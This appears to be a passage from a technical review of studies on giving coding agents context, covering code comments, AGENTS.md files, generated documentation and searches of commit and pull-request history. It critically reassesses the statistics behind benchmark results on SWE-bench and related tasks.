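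### A small gain from the comments

Adding the comments raised Codex's score from 83.2% to 85.4%, a gain of six issues out of 274. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 61.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark and version | All functions in top five | Tool calls per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, no comments | 83.2% | 35.3 | 406,000 |
| Lite, with comments | 85.4% | 33.7 | 446,000 |
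| Verified, no comments | 61.9% | 42.4 | 567,000 |
| Verified, with comments | 63.1% | 40.9 | 618,000 |

Lin and colleagues report *p* = 0.041 for the gain on Lite, a borderline result for one of several measures. On another measure, the share of issues with the right file ranked first fell from 91.2% to 89.8%. The change was in the same direction on both benchmarks, so a small real gain is plausible, but the data don't establish one.

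With the comments, the agent made slightly fewer tool calls but used 9% to 10% more input tokens, because every file it opened was longer. The effect varied a lot between issues. On a Matplotlib issue, the agent found six relevant functions instead of one and used 18% fewer input tokens. On a Django issue, its input tokens doubled.

The researchers also tested whether better localization led to more repairs. They took 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for which the two versions had listed different functions, and gave each list to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 48 tasks with the lists from the commented code, including all 38 that it fixed with the other lists. Ten gains and no losses would be very unlikely by chance. But the comments had produced only about six more fully correct lists across the whole benchmark, so it's unclear where the ten extra repairs came from, though partly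 correct lists may have helped. Over all 500 tasks, the gain would be about two percentage points.

### Variation between runs

Lin and colleagues argue that the main benefit of the comments is consistency. They ran both versions ten times on 50 Lite tasks, first choosing tasks on which the versions had disagreed. The average score was 74.0% without comments and 77.2% with them, and the standard deviation between runs was 4.3 points without comments and 2.2 with them. The standard deviation roughly halved, although the paper describes this as halving the variance. With comments, a typical run differed from the average by about one task instead of two.

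Ten runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and the study's own figures for individual tasks suggest a much smaller effect. The average variance per task fell only from 0.0726 to 0.0626. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a score over 50 tasks should be the square root of that variance divided by 50:

- without comments: √(0.0726 / 50) = 0.038
- with comments: √(0.0626 / 50) = 0.035

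This predicts a drop from 3.8 points to 3.5, so most of the apparent halving is probably luck. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the variance per task also fell by only about 9%, and the researchers found that this decrease was not statistically significant.

The repeated runs are better evidence that the comments improve accuracy. On the Verified tasks, the share with every needed function in the top ten averaged 46.8% with comments and 42.2% without (*p* = 0.023). The gain on the full benchmark is smaller, at 1.4 points, as expected because the 50 tasks favour cases where the two versions disagree.

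### Repository size and the direction of links

Lin and colleagues also varied what the comments contained. Adding details about settings and data flow left the Lite score unchanged and brought the increase in input tokens to 30%. Keeping only the "used by" lines, without the functions that each function calls, lowered the Lite score to 82.4%, below the agent with no comments, and raised the number of tool calls to 55. On Verified, the same change gave a score of 63.3%, and the agent solved one more task than with links in both directions.

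The researchers attribute the difference to repository size. In a large project, some functions are hubs with many connections. If the comments name everything a hub calls, its file turns up in searches for all those names and leads the agent to the wrong place. They recommend links in both directions for projects under 50,000 lines and only "used by" links above 100,000.

The hub problem is plausible, but the two benchmarks are a poor test of the effect of repository size because both take their tasks from the same set of Python projects. The paper gives average sizes of 35,000 lines for Lite and 120,000 for Verified, but it also lists one Django repository at 367,000 lines, and Django issues appear in both benchmarks. A proper test would vary the size of the repository while keeping the kind of task the same.

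## Trials of context files and generated documentation

Agents often ignore a code graph that they have to query, but they can't overlook a context file in the same way, because the harness puts its text into the prompt before the model starts work. A context file holds instructions and project facts for coding agents. Codex loads a file called `AGENTS.md`, Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md`, and GitHub Copilot loads `copilot-instructions.md`. For the online shop, it might look like this:

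```
# Online shop
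## Overview
checkout.py applies discounts. coupons.py checks expiry dates.
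## Testing
Run only the tests for the code you changed.
The full suite takes 20 minutes.
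## Conventions
All times are in UTC.
```

The last line would be enough to decide how to fix the coupon bug. The overview would help less, because a search for "coupon" finds the two files it names anyway.

Developers can write the context file themselves or have an agent write it. Many harnesses have a command, often `/init`, that makes the agent explore the repository and create the file. The prompts built into these harnesses differ, as Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). The Codex and Qwen Code prompts call for an overview of the codebase, while the Claude Code prompt calls for only a high-level one and includes a warning against listing parts that are easy to discover.

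### What developers write in context files

More than 60,000 public repositories have a context file. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories. The median length was 535 words for Copilot files, 485 for Claude Code and 336 for Codex. One bioinformatics library had a file of 21 lines, and a project that builds tools for agents had one of 329 lines in 74 sections.

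The researchers also labelled the contents of 332 files by hand. These are some of their 16 categories:

| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| How to run tests | 75.9% |
| Coding style and other implementation details | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Workflow, such as the use of version control | 65.1% |
| How to build and run the program | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
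| Performance | 14.5% |

Developers often revise context files. Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit, and the median gap between changes was one to three days. In a sample of 100 such changes, 92 affected the instructions. For example, one developer corrected the setup command `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`.

Most changes add text. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three agents. Files that grow this way can easily accumulate outdated instructions, which an agent has no simple way to identify.

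### A trial with four agents

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether context files help agents solve tasks. They couldn't test developer-written files on existing benchmarks, because the format only became standard in August 2025 and the SWE-bench repositories have no such files. So they built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written context files. An agent wrote the task descriptions and hidden tests. The researchers reviewed them all and, for 25 tasks, loosened tests that could have rejected correct solutions.

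They ran four pairs of agent and model on these tasks and on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Each agent generated context files with its own recommended command and attempted each task once per condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Agent and model | Lite, no file | Lite, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
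| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, generated files lowered the resolution rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (*p* = 0.87) and by 2 points on the new tasks (*p* = 0.37). Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points (*p* = 0.21). All three differences could easily be due to chance.

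Agents solved about four percentage points more tasks with developers' files than with generated ones (*p* = 0.038). The paper reports the relative difference, 7%. This was one of four comparisons, and if they were independent and none reflected a real difference, the chance of at least one *p*-value this low would be about one in seven. The results for individual agents are even less certain because each comes from a single run. Qwen Code solved 11 more tasks with the developers' files and Claude Code solved 4 fewer, which might mean that weaker models benefit more.

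The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The cost of reading the file explains little of this. Developers' files averaged 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens. With caching, sending a file that long over Claude Code's average of 45 steps costs as much as 4,600 uncached input tokens, or about 1.4 cents at Sonnet 4.5's price of $3 per million, while Claude Code's average cost rose by 15 cents.

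Agents cost more to run with a context file, mostly because they did more work. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They also followed specific instructions in the file, using `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. GPT-5.2 wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with a generated file, which could mean that the extra instructions made its tasks harder.

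### Overviews and repeated documentation

Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps any agent took before it first touched a file that the accepted fix had changed, even though nearly all the context files generated by three of the four models contained an overview of the codebase. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer with a context file. It often ran commands to find and read the context file, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text into its prompt.

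The researchers then removed one type of content at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, the average cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in the resolution rate. Without the overview, the resolution rate on the new tasks fell from 68.1% to 62.3%, but the drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15), and the rate on SWE-bench Lite barely changed.

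One explanation is that generated files repeat what the agent can read elsewhere in the repository. To test this, the researchers deleted the other documentation, including every Markdown file, the example code and the contents of the `docs` folder. Generated files then improved results by an average of 2.7% across the three agents tested, and did better than the files developers wrote.

This suggests that a generated file is more useful in a poorly documented project, but the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The agents generated the context files before the researchers deleted the documentation, so the agents could copy facts from it. In the shop, an agent could copy the UTC rule from the developer guide into `AGENTS.md`. If the guide had never existed, the agent would have had only the code, which uses local time.

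### A trial in which context files saved time

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured the time and tokens Codex used on tasks from 124 merged pull requests in ten repositories. They chose small pull requests, which changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. For each one, they restored the repository to its state just before the merge and had a language model write a task description from the real change. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, then attempted the task both with and without the project's own `AGENTS.md`.

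| Measure | Without the file | With the file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 163 s | 130 s | −20% |
| Median time | 99 s | 70 s | −29% |
| Mean output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20% |
| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −17% |
| Median input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3% |

The reductions in time and output were statistically significant. Input tokens didn't change significantly, which suggests the file didn't spare the agent much reading.

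Lulla and colleagues looked at 50 of the tasks and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't run tests or otherwise check whether its changes worked. An agent that converts the expiry date inside `is_active` and stops would look more efficient in this study than one that traces the problem to `now`. The study therefore provides evidence about speed, but not about whether the faster runs were equally good.

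### Why the two trials disagree

The two trials' results conflict on effort but not on correctness, which only Gloaguen and colleagues measured. At GPT-6 Astra's price ratios, the average run in Lulla and colleagues' study would cost about 12% less with a context file. In Gloaguen and colleagues' trial, Codex with the closely related GPT-5.2 cost 42% more per task with the developers' files, although a few expensive runs make that average imprecise.

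The choice of agent is therefore not a convincing explanation. The choice of tasks and files may matter more. Lulla and colleagues used only tasks that required small changes, and kept only context files that described the project, its architecture and its conventions. Their 124 tasks also shared ten context files, so one or two unusually helpful files could strongly affect the results. The same is true of the 12 developers' files in the other trial.

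The best-supported explanation is that the effect depends on what the instructions require. Agents follow the file, so an instruction to run every test before committing lengthens a run, while a warning about a slow test suite can shorten it. The 21% saving from deleting the testing section is consistent with this explanation. It remains a hypothesis because neither trial sorted its developers' files by how much work they required.

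### A smaller trial with repeated runs

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared two ways of giving agents context on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The harness either put the whole context file into the prompt or told the agent it could read a set of wiki files as needed. Codex attempted all 17 tasks and Claude Code attempted 15, three times in each condition, for 288 scored runs.

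| Context | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 passed | 30 of 51 passed |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 passed | 29 of 51 passed |
| Wiki files to read when needed | 25 of 45 passed | 27 of 51 passed |

Context made no measurable difference to correctness. For two of the repositories, the wiki files had about 10 and 18 times as many words as the context file, so the last row is also a test of much more text.

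Khatri examined four tasks that the agent had narrowly failed and concluded that it lacked skill more than knowledge. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri then reran this task and one other, and the context file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

The line between skill and knowledge isn't always clear. The context file could have included the rule "refresh tokens before they expire", so the same failure might also count as missing knowledge. These tests show that the existing files lacked what the agent needed, but four tasks are too few to show how often a better file would supply it.

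The null result is also only weak evidence that context files have no effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. Most of the tasks were so easy or so hard that agents got the same result on them in every condition. Detecting a 10-point improvement 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri puts the largest likely effect at 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, so the experiment does not rule out the 2.4-point gain from developers' files found in the larger trial.

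Context seemed to change how Claude Code worked on opshin, a compiler whose context file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. The agent ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the same text as a wiki page. The average time fell from 45 minutes to 34 with either form of context. The effect is plausible, but it comes from only five tasks and isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.125 for time). Codex showed no such reduction.

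### Generated wikis

Some tools write much longer documentation for a repository. DeepWiki produces a page for each major part, with diagrams and references to the relevant files. AutoDoc describes each file and folder. RepoAgent describes each function, using a dependency graph to show the model how the function relates to the rest of the code. *RepoRepair* (2026) proposes limiting the cost by documenting every function and file once, then updating the documentation as the code changes.

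A whole wiki rarely fits in a prompt, so the harness usually retrieves the parts closest to the task. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SWE-agent on 57 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 25 issues without documentation. With up to 4,096 tokens of retrieved documentation, it solved 27 when the text came from DeepWiki, 28 when it came from either AutoDoc or a tool called DocAgent, and 30 when it came from RepoAgent.

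The best result, which the paper describes as a 20% improvement, is a difference of five issues. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about nine percentage points, roughly the size of the gain. Each piece of documentation also came with its file path, so the agent received the results of a semantic search as well as the text. A fairer comparison would have retrieved raw source code in the same way.

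In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked models which files implemented a described feature. They scored the answers by F1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32 with no documentation, 57 with DeepWiki and 71 with RepoAgent. It scored 68 with only the project's existing comments, docstrings and guides. Agents can already read these, so most of the benefit doesn't require a generated wiki.

### Descriptions of code that the agent can read

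In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) tested generated descriptions with and without access to the code. They first developed a prompt for writing good descriptions. One model described a file, another rebuilt it from the description alone, and the researchers ran the original tests on the result. They kept changes to the prompt that raised the score. The final prompt called for details such as every import, exact constants and the conditions for each error.

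They then hid the file that needed fixing in 11 tasks from SymPy and had Gemini 3.5 Flash write a complete replacement. Its code passed an average of 8% of the tests when the model had only the issue, 21% when it also had a description from the original prompt, and 71% when the description came from the improved prompt.

With the repository available as usual, the advantage disappeared. On 58 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 when given only the issue and 29 when given an added description of about 80 words. It solved five tasks only without the description and one only with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22). In a smaller test on 15 Django tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 with only the issue, 8 with a short description and 4 with a full one. The researchers suggest that a full description encourages the model to rewrite the file instead of making a small change.

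Arman and Molybog describe their null result with code available as robust, but they are too confident. Their main experiment lost 41 of its 99 tasks because at least one version produced no edit that could be scored. To check that their setup could detect a real benefit, they tested notes from related tasks. Those notes raised the number solved from 14 to 15 out of 29, which is too small a difference to show that the setup could detect one.

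### Rules that the code does not show

In Arman and Molybog's experiments, documentation helped most when it described intended behavior that the code didn't follow. They wrote three small programs that each broke an intended rule. One decided who could access a resource by checking a list of permissions in order, when it was supposed to check them by priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority. A small Gemini model had to add a function to each program that followed its intended rule. The model failed all three attempts on each program without a description of the rule and succeeded in all three with one.

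The researchers then tried documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that writes wikis for coding agents. The documentation correctly stated that the program checked permissions in order and ignored priority. The task required the opposite behavior, and the model failed all four attempts.

A generated wiki could fail in the same way on the coupon bug. A tool that reads `clock.py` would document that `now` returns the server's local time, and might present this as the shop's convention. Only a person, an older document or the project's history could supply the rule about UTC. The experiment used very small programs built to make this point, so it shows that such a rule can matter, but not how often real tasks depend on one.

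### Which types of instruction help rebuild a library

*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, October 2026) compared all 31 combinations of five types of content in `AGENTS.md` files. For each of five very simple Python libraries, an agent wrote one file per combination. In a separate run, an agent then had to rebuild the library from that file alone. The study did this with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, and ran each library's original tests on the rebuilt code.

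None of Gemma 4's libraries passed all their tests, while 20 of GPT-5.4's (about 13%) did. The table shows the share that passed among the 80 files containing each type of content.

| Content in the file | GPT-5.4 libraries that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Steps for rebuilding the library | 16.25% |
| Testing | 12.50% |
| Descriptions of functions | 11.25% |
| Overview of the repository | 7.50% |
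| Implementation details | 6.25% |

These figures imply that 6 of the 80 libraries whose files had an overview passed, compared with 14 of roughly 75 without one. That doesn't show that overviews do harm, because each combination had only one run per library and the agents sometimes included content that the researchers had told them to leave out. Polandra and colleagues found that adding more types of content didn't reliably help, and the highest pass rates came from files with one to three types.

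As in *RECUBE*, the agent had to rebuild missing code, while an agent fixing a bug can read the existing code. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what a context file for an existing project should contain.

### Guidance based on failures

An agent that only reads a repository learns what the code contains. If it also tries to do some work, it can learn what goes wrong. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, used this idea to improve generated guidance. They started with a short summary of each repository's structure, along with general advice such as reproducing a failure before editing. A model then repeated these steps three to five times:

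1. Invent ten bug-fixing tasks for the repository.
2. Write a patch for each one, using the current guidance.
3. Judge each attempt and identify what the guidance lacked.
4. Revise the guidance, keeping it under 3,000 characters.

The researchers compared results on SWE-bench Verified over four trials, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both to write the guidance and to solve the tasks. The agent resolved 25.5% of tasks with no guidance, 28.3% with the original summary and 33.0% with the revised guidance. The revised guidance did significantly better than the other two conditions (*p* < 0.001), which is the clearest gain in solved tasks from a generated context file.

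The gain came from submitting more testable patches. With the revised guidance, the share of tasks on which the agent submitted one was 14.5 percentage points higher. In every condition, about 59% of the testable patches were correct. The researchers had limited the model's context to 16,000 tokens, so it could easily lose track of its work before finishing. An agent with a larger context that already submits a patch for nearly every task would have much less to gain.

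The guidance also transferred poorly to a Nemotron model from Nvidia, where it disrupted the agent's work. About half of the 104 lines added during revision were about procedure, such as noting the name of a failing test before fixing it, and another 30% were about the repository's structure. The procedural advice may mostly correct errors that one model tends to make.

Setup instructions are easier to check because an agent can run them. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) describes a system that tries to install a project, repairs the commands when they fail, and saves a working version for later agents. The system set up 95.9% of the repositories in one benchmark, but only 26.2% without the repair step. This is good evidence for testing setup instructions before saving them, though the experiment didn't measure whether the instructions helped agents fix issues.

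### Documentation for outside libraries

A repository's files may contain little information about the outside libraries it uses, so the model has to remember how they work or look them up. DocPrompting, a system from 2022, retrieved pages from manuals and added them to the prompt, which helped models use functions they hadn't seen in training. In 2024, CodeRAG-Bench found that the right documents could improve a model's code, but search tools often failed to find them and weaker models often failed to use them.

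More recent systems are designed to return only the useful parts of a page. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes one that identifies which libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, extracts the import statements and code examples, and discards the explanations. This saves space but could remove a warning, such as a note that a date library's example for getting the current time returns local time.

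The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that this kind of retrieval works best when the model doesn't reliably know which function to use. That is most likely with private or little-known libraries, and with libraries that have changed since the model was trained. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) groups such changes by whether the library added a function, modified it or marked it as obsolete.

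A coding agent can also read the installed library's source code, or call a function and read the error message, so documentation is most useful for facts the agent can't learn from the code or the errors, such as which of two working functions the library's developers plan to remove.

### What belongs in a context file

The strongest case is for including rules that an agent can't work out from the code, which in the shop's context file means the line about UTC. The direct evidence comes from a few artificial programs, but the reason such rules help is simple, and they add just a few tokens.

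There is also some support for including specific commands and warnings, because agents reliably follow them. For the same reason, it makes sense to leave out instructions that create unnecessary work. The shop's warning about its 20-minute test suite could save time, while a general instruction to test thoroughly would probably raise the cost without helping the agent solve more tasks.

Style instructions are harder to judge from these trials because hidden tests check what the code does, not whether it follows the team's conventions. Such instructions can still change what an agent writes. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a system automatically revised its rules to produce shorter code, and the average length fell from 8.5 lines to 5.7 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. A team that values shorter code may want such rules even if the resolution rate stays the same.

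Overviews have the least evidence in their favor, though more than half of real context files include one. They didn't help agents find the right file sooner, and generated ones mostly repeat text already in the repository. They might be worth including in a project with little other documentation, especially if they name connections that a search would miss. For the shop, an overview that listed `clock.py` as the source of every expiry check would be more useful than one that listed only `checkout.py` and `coupons.py`.

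## Commit history as a source of knowledge

For the coupon bug, the commit history can supply the UTC rule that a generated wiki would miss. Suppose the agent searches the shop's commit messages for "expir" and finds the following:

```
Store coupon expiry dates in UTC

Customers abroad saw the wrong expiry date.

 admin.py         |  4 ++--
 convert_dates.py | 18 ++++++++++++++++++
```

The message gives the reason for the change. `clock.py` isn't in the list of files, so the local time in `now` is a leftover.

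Most projects keep their commit history in Git, and any agent with a shell can search it. `git log` lists commits and can filter them by message, `git log -S` finds commits that added or removed a piece of text, and `git blame` labels each line of a file with the last commit that changed it.

### What history adds to the current files

Besides the reasons for changes, commit history shows which files tend to change together, even if no call or import connects them. If most commits that add a type of coupon edit both `coupons.py` and an email template, an agent that has edited only `coupons.py` has reason to check the template. Past fixes show where in the code the cause of a similar complaint was. Pull request discussions may also include designs that reviewers rejected, which don't appear in the current code.

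How much an agent can learn from the commit history depends on how programmers divided their work into commits. One large commit and a series of small ones can contain the same changes, but *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) points out that they are not equally useful to reviewers, people tracing a bug, and tools that search the history.

The simplest way to find relevant history is to run `git blame` on the faulty lines. In *HAFixAgent*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this was possible for 71.1% of 854 Java bugs and 87.4% of 501 Python bugs. The fixes for the rest only added new lines, so there was no existing line to trace.

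A repair agent then received the location of each bug and information from the last commit to change the buggy lines. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the strongest of three models, the best of three ways to present this history raised the number of repaired bugs by 4.4% in Java (about 23 bugs) and 1.1% in Python (about 4 bugs). Weaker models gained up to 64.3%. The headline comparison shows a much larger difference, with 684 Java bugs repaired with history and 522 without. But the 684 includes every bug repaired in any of three runs, one for each way to present the history, while the agent without history had only one run. The extra attempts could account for much of the difference.

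`git blame` would not help with the coupon bug. It would return the commit that introduced `now`, and that code was correct at the time. A later commit caused the bug by converting the expiry dates without changing `clock.py`, so the agent has to find that commit by its subject.

### A searchable memory of past commits

*Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepoMem, a system for this kind of search. RepoMem adds two stores of information to LocAgent, the agent that navigates a code graph.

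The first store holds the 7,000 commits before the issue. The agent writes a query, often written as an imagined commit message, and BM25 ranks the real messages against it. Each result includes the message and the names of the edited files. The agent can then open a commit to read its full changes and any linked issue.

The second store holds summaries of the 200 files that programmers edited most often in those commits. Files that change often are more likely to contain bugs. In Django, these 200 files included 83.1% of the files that the agent had to find. A language model wrote the summaries at an average cost of 23 cents each, or about $46 per repository.

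In one issue, Django generated a database migration script with a missing import. LocAgent found some related code but stopped before it reached the file that writes the import statements. Searching the commit messages for "migration" and "import" returns several earlier fixes in the same part of the project, and the stored summary of the file LocAgent missed mentions import statements.

The researchers tested RepoMem with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and on 130 newer tasks from SWE-bench-live. They also passed its results on Verified to the part of Agentless that writes patches.

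| System | All files to change in top five, Verified | All files to change in top five, Live | Tasks resolved, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocAgent | 71.6% | 63.1% | 37.0% |
| With past commits only | 74.3% | 64.6% | 38.8% |
| With file summaries only | 72.8% | 63.9% | 37.6% |
| RepoMem, with both | 76.5% | 66.2% | 40.4% |

Past commits helped more than summaries, and the two together helped most. The system resolved only four more issues on SWE-bench-live, and 17 more on SWE-bench Verified, where the gain was 3.4 percentage points. If the two Verified runs were independent, the standard error of that gain would be about 3.1 points, so it could be due to chance.

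The localization gain on Verified is a net 24 issues, 17 of them from Django. Wang and colleagues used mainly Django to develop the system and choose the number of summaries, so the settings may suit Django unusually well.

They also conclude that projects with long histories benefit most. Their main evidence is a group of small projects, averaging 4,500 commits, where accuracy fell from 67.4% to 54.3%, a drop of six issues. There is no such pattern among the larger projects. The biggest gains were in pytest and Sphinx, which have the shortest histories of the seven, while Astropy gained nothing. This isn't surprising, because the system used at most 7,000 commits from any project.

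The search method made a large difference. On Django, LocAgent with no memory put all the right files in its top five for 72.3% of issues. Searching the memory with embeddings raised this only to 73.6%, while BM25 raised it to 77.9% when it split text at spaces and to 79.7% when it used a word splitter that recognizes names in code. The researchers suggest that embeddings confuse names such as `MigrationWriter` and `OperationWriter`, which are close in meaning but do different jobs.

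Searching commits showed larger effects in two other systems. MemCoder, the system in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026), used DeepSeek-V3.2 to resolve 389 of the 500 Verified tasks with commit search and 358 without it, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

In *Code Researcher* (2025), an agent running GPT-4o prevented 96 of 200 Linux kernel crashes (48%) with a tool that searches commits and 76 (38%) without it. This is weaker evidence for the tool than it looks, because the paper tested the agent without the tool only on the 96 crashes that the full version had already prevented. The agent without the tool therefore couldn't score above 96, and even an identical agent would probably have failed on a few of those crashes in a second run.

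### Pull requests as linked cards

A commit search returns changes that resemble the query, so it can miss the change an agent needs if that change uses different words. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects past changes to one another, much as a code graph connects functions.

Chronos starts from merged pull requests. For each one, a language model reads the description, discussion and patch, then writes a card with four parts: a short summary, a list of symptoms and affected components, the motivation for the change, and the solution with its pitfalls. A card for the shop's UTC change could record that local dates had confused customers abroad, and that any code comparing these dates with the current time must also use UTC. Because Chronos leaves out unmerged pull requests, it can record a rejected design only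 if reviewers discussed it in a pull request that was later merged.

A program then links the cards. The strongest links join pull requests that edited mostly the same files, or that continued work on files another one had created. Explicit references and follow-up work by the same author count for less, and shared reviewers or milestones for least. A search finds up to five cards by comparing embeddings of their summaries, then follows links for up to three steps and adds up to five more. It scores each linked card as follows:

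score = *a* × exp(−*h* / 3) × (1 + Σ *w*)

Here *a* is the similarity between the query and the card where the path began, *h* is the number of links in the path, and the sum is over the links' weights *w*. Suppose the UTC card has a similarity of 0.8. A card it links to by an explicit reference (weight 0.7) scores 0.8 × 0.72 × 1.7 = 0.97. A card that only shares a milestone with it (weight 0.3) scores 0.75. The formula can also favor more distant changes. If each link has a weight of 1.2, a card two steps away scores 1.40, while a card one step away scores 1.26.

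The agent sees the summaries and symptoms of these cards and chooses which to read in full. In the complete system, two agents with different instructions each write a patch, and a third agent searches the cards itself and then picks one of the two patches.

| Benchmark and model | Agent alone | With Chronos |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, average of six models | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | 76.4% | 79.8% |
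| The same, with mini-SWE-agent | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax M2.5 | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| FEA-Bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 | 41.0% | 43.5% |

All rows except the third use SWE-agent. FEA-Bench Lite has 200 tasks, each adding a new feature, so the gain there is five tasks. On Verified, all six models improved. Five runs of the full Chronos system with MiniMax M2.5 scored between 79.6% and 80.6%, so variation between Chronos runs is unlikely to explain its lead over SWE-agent.

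Part of Chronos's lead over SWE-agent may not come from commit history. Chronos writes two patches and selects the better one, while SWE-agent writes only one. The fairest comparison would give SWE-agent a second attempt and a selector, but no cards. The closest available test kept the cards but used only one of Chronos's two patch-writing agents at a time. These two versions solved 392 and 389 of the 500 tasks, compared with 382 for SWE-agent and 399 for the full system. The cards and the new instructions together therefore added seven to ten tasks, based on single runs.

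The links improved the search results. Two members of the research team rated ten cards for each of 100 tasks. They judged an average of 2.87 cards per task useful when the search followed links, and 1.24 when it ranked cards only by similarity. Following links also raised the share of tasks with at least one useful card from 68% to 89%. Links between pull requests that edited the same files contributed most, and shared reviewers and milestones contributed little.

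The links had a much smaller effect on solved tasks. Without them, the full system solved 395 tasks, four fewer than with them. That is slightly below the range of the five repeated runs, so a small real benefit is plausible, but the version without links ran only once. More than doubling the number of useful cards raised the resolution rate by about one point at most.

### Lessons from past repairs

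Lingxi and SWE-Exp also draw on past fixes, but turn each one into a general lesson before an agent sees it. In Lingxi (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model studies an old issue and its accepted patch, works out how a developer could have got from one to the other, and removes the details specific to that case. Several agents then analyze the new issue, each with the lesson from a different old issue.

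On a sample of 218 Verified tasks, Lingxi resolved 74.8% with these lessons, 68.3% with the original issues and patches, and 67.7% with no history. The sample is small, but the original issues and patches seem to have added almost nothing. In one Django issue, for example, copying an earlier patch would not work. The issue asked for an option to skip system checks in the `runserver` command. The earlier patch had added the same option to other commands through a standard setting, which `runserver` ignores.

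An agent may disregard good lessons. Yang and colleagues examined 20 of Lingxi's failures and found that in 15, the agent had relevant knowledge but followed its own mistaken reasoning instead.

*SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes its lessons from an agent's own earlier attempts, including failed ones. With DeepSeek-V3, the system resolved 42.0% of Verified tasks with one lesson per issue, about 38% with none, and 39.0% with four. Replacing the lessons with the original issues and patches lowered the score to 36.0%. Lessons could also mislead the agent. An early version required the planning agent to cite them, and it kept relying on them even after the code it had seen gave it reason not to.

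### A vendor's test on history questions

Entire, a company that stores and searches the records of agents' work, tested its own search tool on questions about why code is the way it is. *Introducing Agentic Search for Code and Context* (Drenova, 2026) describes nine real questions from the company's staff, such as why a rate limiter counts inputs instead of requests. Two Claude agents answered each question ten times. Both had the full Git history and GitHub's command-line tool, and one also had Entire's search.

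| Measure | Git and GitHub | With Entire's search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Tokens per question | 547,000 | 262,000 |
| Cost per question | $0.38 | $0.23 |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from one question, which the agent answered correctly all ten times with the search and never without it. On the other eight questions, it scored 71 out of 80 with the search and 70 without. Entire's index also includes transcripts of the sessions in which agents wrote the code, so the two agents differed in what they could find as well as in how they searched. The search substantially reduced token use, but the company chose the questions from its own history, as Drenova acknowledges.

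### When the history contains the answer

The main threat to all experiments that use commit history is that a benchmark's copy of the repository may contain later commits, including the accepted fix.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description mentioned an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the commit log for that number to find the original fix, then opened the commit. A developer would sensibly do the same, but the result doesn't show whether the agent could have written the fix itself.

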